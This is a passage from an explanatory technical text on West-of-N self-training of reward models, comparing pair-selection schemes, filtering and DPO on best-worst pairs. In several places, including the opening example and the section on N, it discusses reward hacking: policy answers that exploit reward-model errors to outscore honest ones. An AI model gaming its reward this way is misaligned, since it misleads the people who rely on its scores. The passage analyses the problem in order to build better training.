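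A correct label isn't enough to make a pair useful, either. In the earlier example, the reward model scores honest answers exactly, but 1% of answers are exploits that outscore every honest one, so with 64 candidates an exploit is the winner for 47% of prompts. If exploits are worth as much as an average answer, these labels are almost always correct, because the loser is the worst of about 63 honest answers. Even if exploits are two standard deviations worse than average, about three quarters of the labels are correct, because the worst of 63 honest answers is about 2.3 standard deviations below average. Training on these mostly correct labels teaches the reward model that exploits beat honest answers. If the scores of honest answers had a reliability of only 0.5, the worst-scored one would often be better than its score suggests, and only about a third of the labels favouring exploits two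 standard deviations below average would be correct.

### The ablation on summaries

Pace and colleagues tested the method on Reddit post summaries (the TL;DR dataset), Anthropic's helpful and harmless conversations, and UltraFeedback, a set of general prompts with answers that GPT-4 rated. The language models and reward models had 11 billion parameters (T5) for the first two datasets and 2 billion (Gemma) for the third. These models are small by current standards, and the results date from 2024.

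The West-of-N paper trained the base model on half of the preference data and sampled 64 answers to each prompt in the other half. The new reward model then trained on equal numbers of original comparisons and West-of-N pairs, which allowed a comparison with adding the other half's human labels instead. West-of-N helped as much or more, raising accuracy by up to about 2.3 points, while doubling the human data added about 1 point. The paper suggests that the human comparisons helped less because their answers often came from other models.

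The West-of-N paper compares its method with weaker forms of self-training on the summaries. Ordinary self-training samples two answers per prompt and uses the base model to pick the winner. The win rate in the table is the share of 1,000 prompts on which the reward model's choice among 64 answers beat a single answer from the same language model. A smaller model, trained on separate human comparisons, judged which answer was better.

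| Reward model's training data | Accuracy on held-out human comparisons | Accuracy on high-confidence comparisons | Best-of-64 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the human comparisons | 70.9% | 78.0% | 85.2% |
| Plus ordinary self-training pairs | 70.2% | 76.6% | 85.0% |
| Plus best-against-random pairs | 69.5% | 76.1% | 87.0% |
| Plus West-of-N pairs | 72.5% | 79.7% | 90.4% |

With 1,000 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about one point, so West-of-N's 5.2-point lead over the baseline is clear, but the 1.8-point lead from pairing the best sample with a random one could be due to chance. Ordinary self-training also used the language model's own answers and didn't help, so training on those answers can't by itself explain West-of-N's gain.

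Best-against-random pairs gave the lowest accuracy but the second-highest win rate. The winner in these pairs is always a top-scored answer, so the reward model may learn to recognise excellent answers but not to rank ordinary ones. The human test set mostly contains pairs of ordinary answers.

The accuracy gain may also come partly from copying the side-by-side base model, a more accurate type of model. On the summaries, the new reward model scored 72.5%, 1.6 points above a reward model trained only on the human comparisons. The side-by-side base model also scored 72.5%.

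The gains carried over to reinforcement learning. After PPO training, GPT-4 preferred the summarisation model trained with the West-of-N reward model to one whose reward model was trained on all the human comparisons. The gains were smaller where the base model was worse, as on Anthropic's helpfulness data. Under the normal model, a base model with a reliability of 0.2 labels only about 83% of West-of-8 pairs correctly.

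### How many candidates, which pairs and how many rounds

Pace and colleagues also varied N on the summaries. The extra pairs made the reward model worse at N = 2 but improved it at larger N, and the gains grew with N. GPT-4 agreed with a growing share of the labels, eventually a larger share than for high-confidence human comparisons. The chosen answers became less probable under the language model as N grew, but even at N = 64 they were orders of magnitude more probable than the answers in the human data.

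Pace and colleagues saw no reversal of the trend up to N = 64. They had expected one, because best-of-n reverses when the top-scoring samples start to be ones that exploit the reward model's errors. Their result is weak evidence about larger N, since the KL divergence of best-of-64 from the model's own output distribution is only about 3.2 nats, and Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models peak later.

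Two filters improved the results further. The first kept only the pairs on which the base model was most confident, which improved both accuracy and the win rate. The second dropped the pairs whose answers the language model was least likely to write. It improved accuracy less than the first but raised the quality of the best-of-64 answers more. Pace and colleagues chose both cutoffs by performance on validation data.

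In an iterated version, the language model was trained with reinforcement learning and then generated new answers, which the latest reward model labelled. Repeating this further improved the best-of-64 answers, as judged by another model, but reduced the accuracy gains on human comparisons. Pace and colleagues attribute the difference to the human comparisons containing answers from other models. But the judge's scores would also keep rising if the judge and the reward model made the same mistake, so human ratings of the selected answers would be a useful check.

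In *GRAM-R²*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) tested on a larger scale how much filtering works best. Their reward model writes an explanation before it names the better answer. In each of three rounds, it labelled 750,000 examples from the Stack Exchange question sites, and a separate model wrote a justification for each label. The team then discarded malformed outputs, kept the 500,000 most confident labels and retrained the reward model on these and the earlier data.

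Keeping 500,000 examples per round gave better accuracy on two reward-model benchmarks than keeping 300,000 or 700,000. Wang and colleagues attribute this result to a trade-off between too little information and too many wrong labels. The test compared only three sizes, and as with the filter on programming problems in the previous section, a tighter cutoff changed both the amount and the quality of the data.

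The normal model gives a rough estimate of such a filter's effect. At a reliability of 0.5, if a developer keeps the share q of random pairs with the widest score gaps, the labels are correct with an average probability of 1 − q/4. Keeping 500,000 of 750,000 pairs would raise label accuracy from 75% to 83%, and keeping 300,000 would raise it to 90%. To match the 96% accuracy of West-of-8 pairs, the developer would have to keep only 16% of random pairs, which takes 12.5 sampled answers for each pair kept, compared with 8 for West-of-8. West-of-N also keeps a pair for every prompt.

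Self-training accounted for only a small part of Wang and colleagues' improvement. Their 8-billion-parameter model scored 85.7% on the benchmark RM-Bench, compared with 79.2% for a similar model trained only on the same labelled data. A variant that self-trained without written explanations scored 80.4%.

### What the extreme pairs leave out

Clean labels are only one requirement for good training data. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, an analysis from May 2026, asks what a reward model learns from best-of-N pairs when every label is correct. When winner and loser come from separate draws, the Bradley-Terry fit recovers the logarithm of how often an answer wins divided by how often it loses. For an answer at quantile u, this gives, up to a constant:

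- (N−1) ln u for pairs of a best and a random answer, which is also the reshaped reward of top-1 selection;
- (N−1) ln(u/(1−u)) for pairs of a best and a worst answer.

Both formulas rank the answers correctly but space them differently. With N = 8, moving from the 90th to the 99th percentile adds 0.67 points for best-against-random pairs and 16.8 points for best-against-worst pairs. A reward model trained on best-against-random pairs therefore barely separates good answers from excellent ones, though best-of-N sampling depends on that distinction.

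In West-of-N, both answers in a pair come from the same batch, so the winner always outscores the loser, and the reward model can keep reducing its loss by scaling up its scores without limit. The analysis proves that, if scores are bounded, the learned reward approaches the formula above exponentially fast as N grows. Convergence is this fast only because, for very large N, both kinds of data consist almost entirely of one comparison, between the best and the worst answer the model can give. Sixty-four samples from a language model are far too few for this to happen.

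The collapse also shows why large N can hurt. The margin between two answers in the learned reward grows in proportion to N, which makes their order easier to learn from few examples. But as N grows, the comparisons cover less of the range of answers. Nearly all best-against-random pairs end up including the single best answer, and best-against-worst pairs end up leaving out the middle of the range. The reward model then has to extrapolate to compare two ordinary answers.

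In a synthetic experiment that paired best answers with independent random ones, larger N worked better with few pairs and worse with many. From 8,192 pairs onward, N = 2 matched or beat larger values, and at 131,072 pairs it beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points. This reversal didn't appear with text. Reward models trained on answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did equally well with 2,048 pairs at N = 16 and 8,192 pairs at N = 2, and the N = 2 pairs needed half as many sampled answers. Best-against-worst pairs beat best-against-random pairs when there were few pairs and did about equally well when there were many.

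According to the analysis, developers should use a large N when labels are expensive, and a small N with more pairs when a model can label them easily. Pace and colleagues found that N = 2 did harm, even though West-of-N labels are easy to produce, which would favour a small N. The results differ because the analysis assumes perfect labels. When the labels come from an imperfect reward model, a large N also makes them more reliable.

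Whether near-ties are worth keeping also depends on who labels them. Pace and colleagues note that removing low-confidence pairs from human data made reward models worse in earlier work, whereas removing them from West-of-N data helped. They suggest that near-ties are informative when people label them. On this view, the two sources complement each other, because people can judge the close pairs while the base model adds the easy ones.

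The mix of answers in the pool also affects accuracy. Further tests with N = 4 made certain answers more or less common before selection. On a safety dataset, adding low-scoring answers improved accuracy, while adding high-scoring ones reduced it substantially. Adding high-scoring answers also reduced accuracy on school mathematics, where the test compared correct solutions with high-scoring wrong ones. The proposed explanation is that a pair is easiest to learn when many other answers fall between its two members in quality.

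### Training the language model on the pairs

Developers also use best-worst pairs to train the language model directly, with DPO. Pace and colleagues list three projects that did this at about the same time as their own, among them *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan and colleagues, 2024), in which the language model also judges its own answers, and SimPO (Meng and colleagues, 2024). They say these projects achieved state-of-the-art benchmark results, but those scores are for complete systems and can't show how much the choice of pair contributed. Other methods, such as RS-DPO (Khaki and colleagues, 2024), pair the best answer with a random one.

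With p for the old model, q for the new one and α for the weight that keeps them close, the DPO loss on a pair is

$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\alpha \ln\frac{q(\text{winner})}{p(\text{winner})} - \alpha \ln\frac{q(\text{loser})}{p(\text{loser})}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with α ln(q/p) in place of a score, so the formula for best-against-worst pairs applies here too. If the winner and loser came from separate draws, the ideal model would multiply each answer's old probability by a factor proportional to

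$$\left(\frac{u}{1-u}\right)^{(N-1)/\alpha}$$

For N = 8 and α = 0.1, the exponent is 70. When a model has very many possible answers, an exponent of 1 already puts essentially all the probability at the very top of the ranking. Top-1 selection from eight candidates can make an answer at most eight times as common, but DPO on the same candidates has no such limit. Real training stops long before reaching the ideal optimum, so the learning rate and the number of steps largely determine how far the model moves.

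BoNBoN also trains on the best and worst of n samples, and it sets a fixed target for the gap in log-probability between them, which is 18.1 nats for n = 8. DPO with α = 0.1 is still widening the gap when it reaches that value, and the gradient of its loss with respect to the gap is 28% of its initial size.

DPO also pushes the model away from the loser, whereas basic self-training ignores rejected answers. In the normal model with a reliability of 0.5 and eight candidates, the worst-scored answer is truly better than the model's average answer for one prompt in nine. Systematic errors again cause the lasting damage. For example, if the reward model consistently underrates answers that are terse or in an unfamiliar dialect, DPO makes them rarer on every prompt where they score lowest.

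The length bias from the table carries over in the same way. With N = 8, the longer answer is preferred in 77% of the pairs, and the loss trains the model to write more like the preferred answers in every respect. A reward model trained on West-of-N pairs is also trained on an equal number of original comparisons, but a language model trained only on its own best and worst answers gets no data that contradicts the bias. A self-rewarding model could also favour its own habits both when it writes answers and when it judges them.

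With eight candidates, pairing the best sample with a random one reduces the share of pairs in which the winner is longer to 66%, but label accuracy also falls, from 96% to 83%. Pairs with a small score gap would vary less in length, but their labels would be nearly random unless people checked them. The May 2026 analysis trained only reward models and lists the effect of these choices on the final language model as an open question.

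As with top-1 selection, correcting a known bias in the scores works better than changing the selection rule. Subtracting the length term makes the longer answer the preferred one in exactly half of the best-worst pairs, and the labels are at least as accurate as before.
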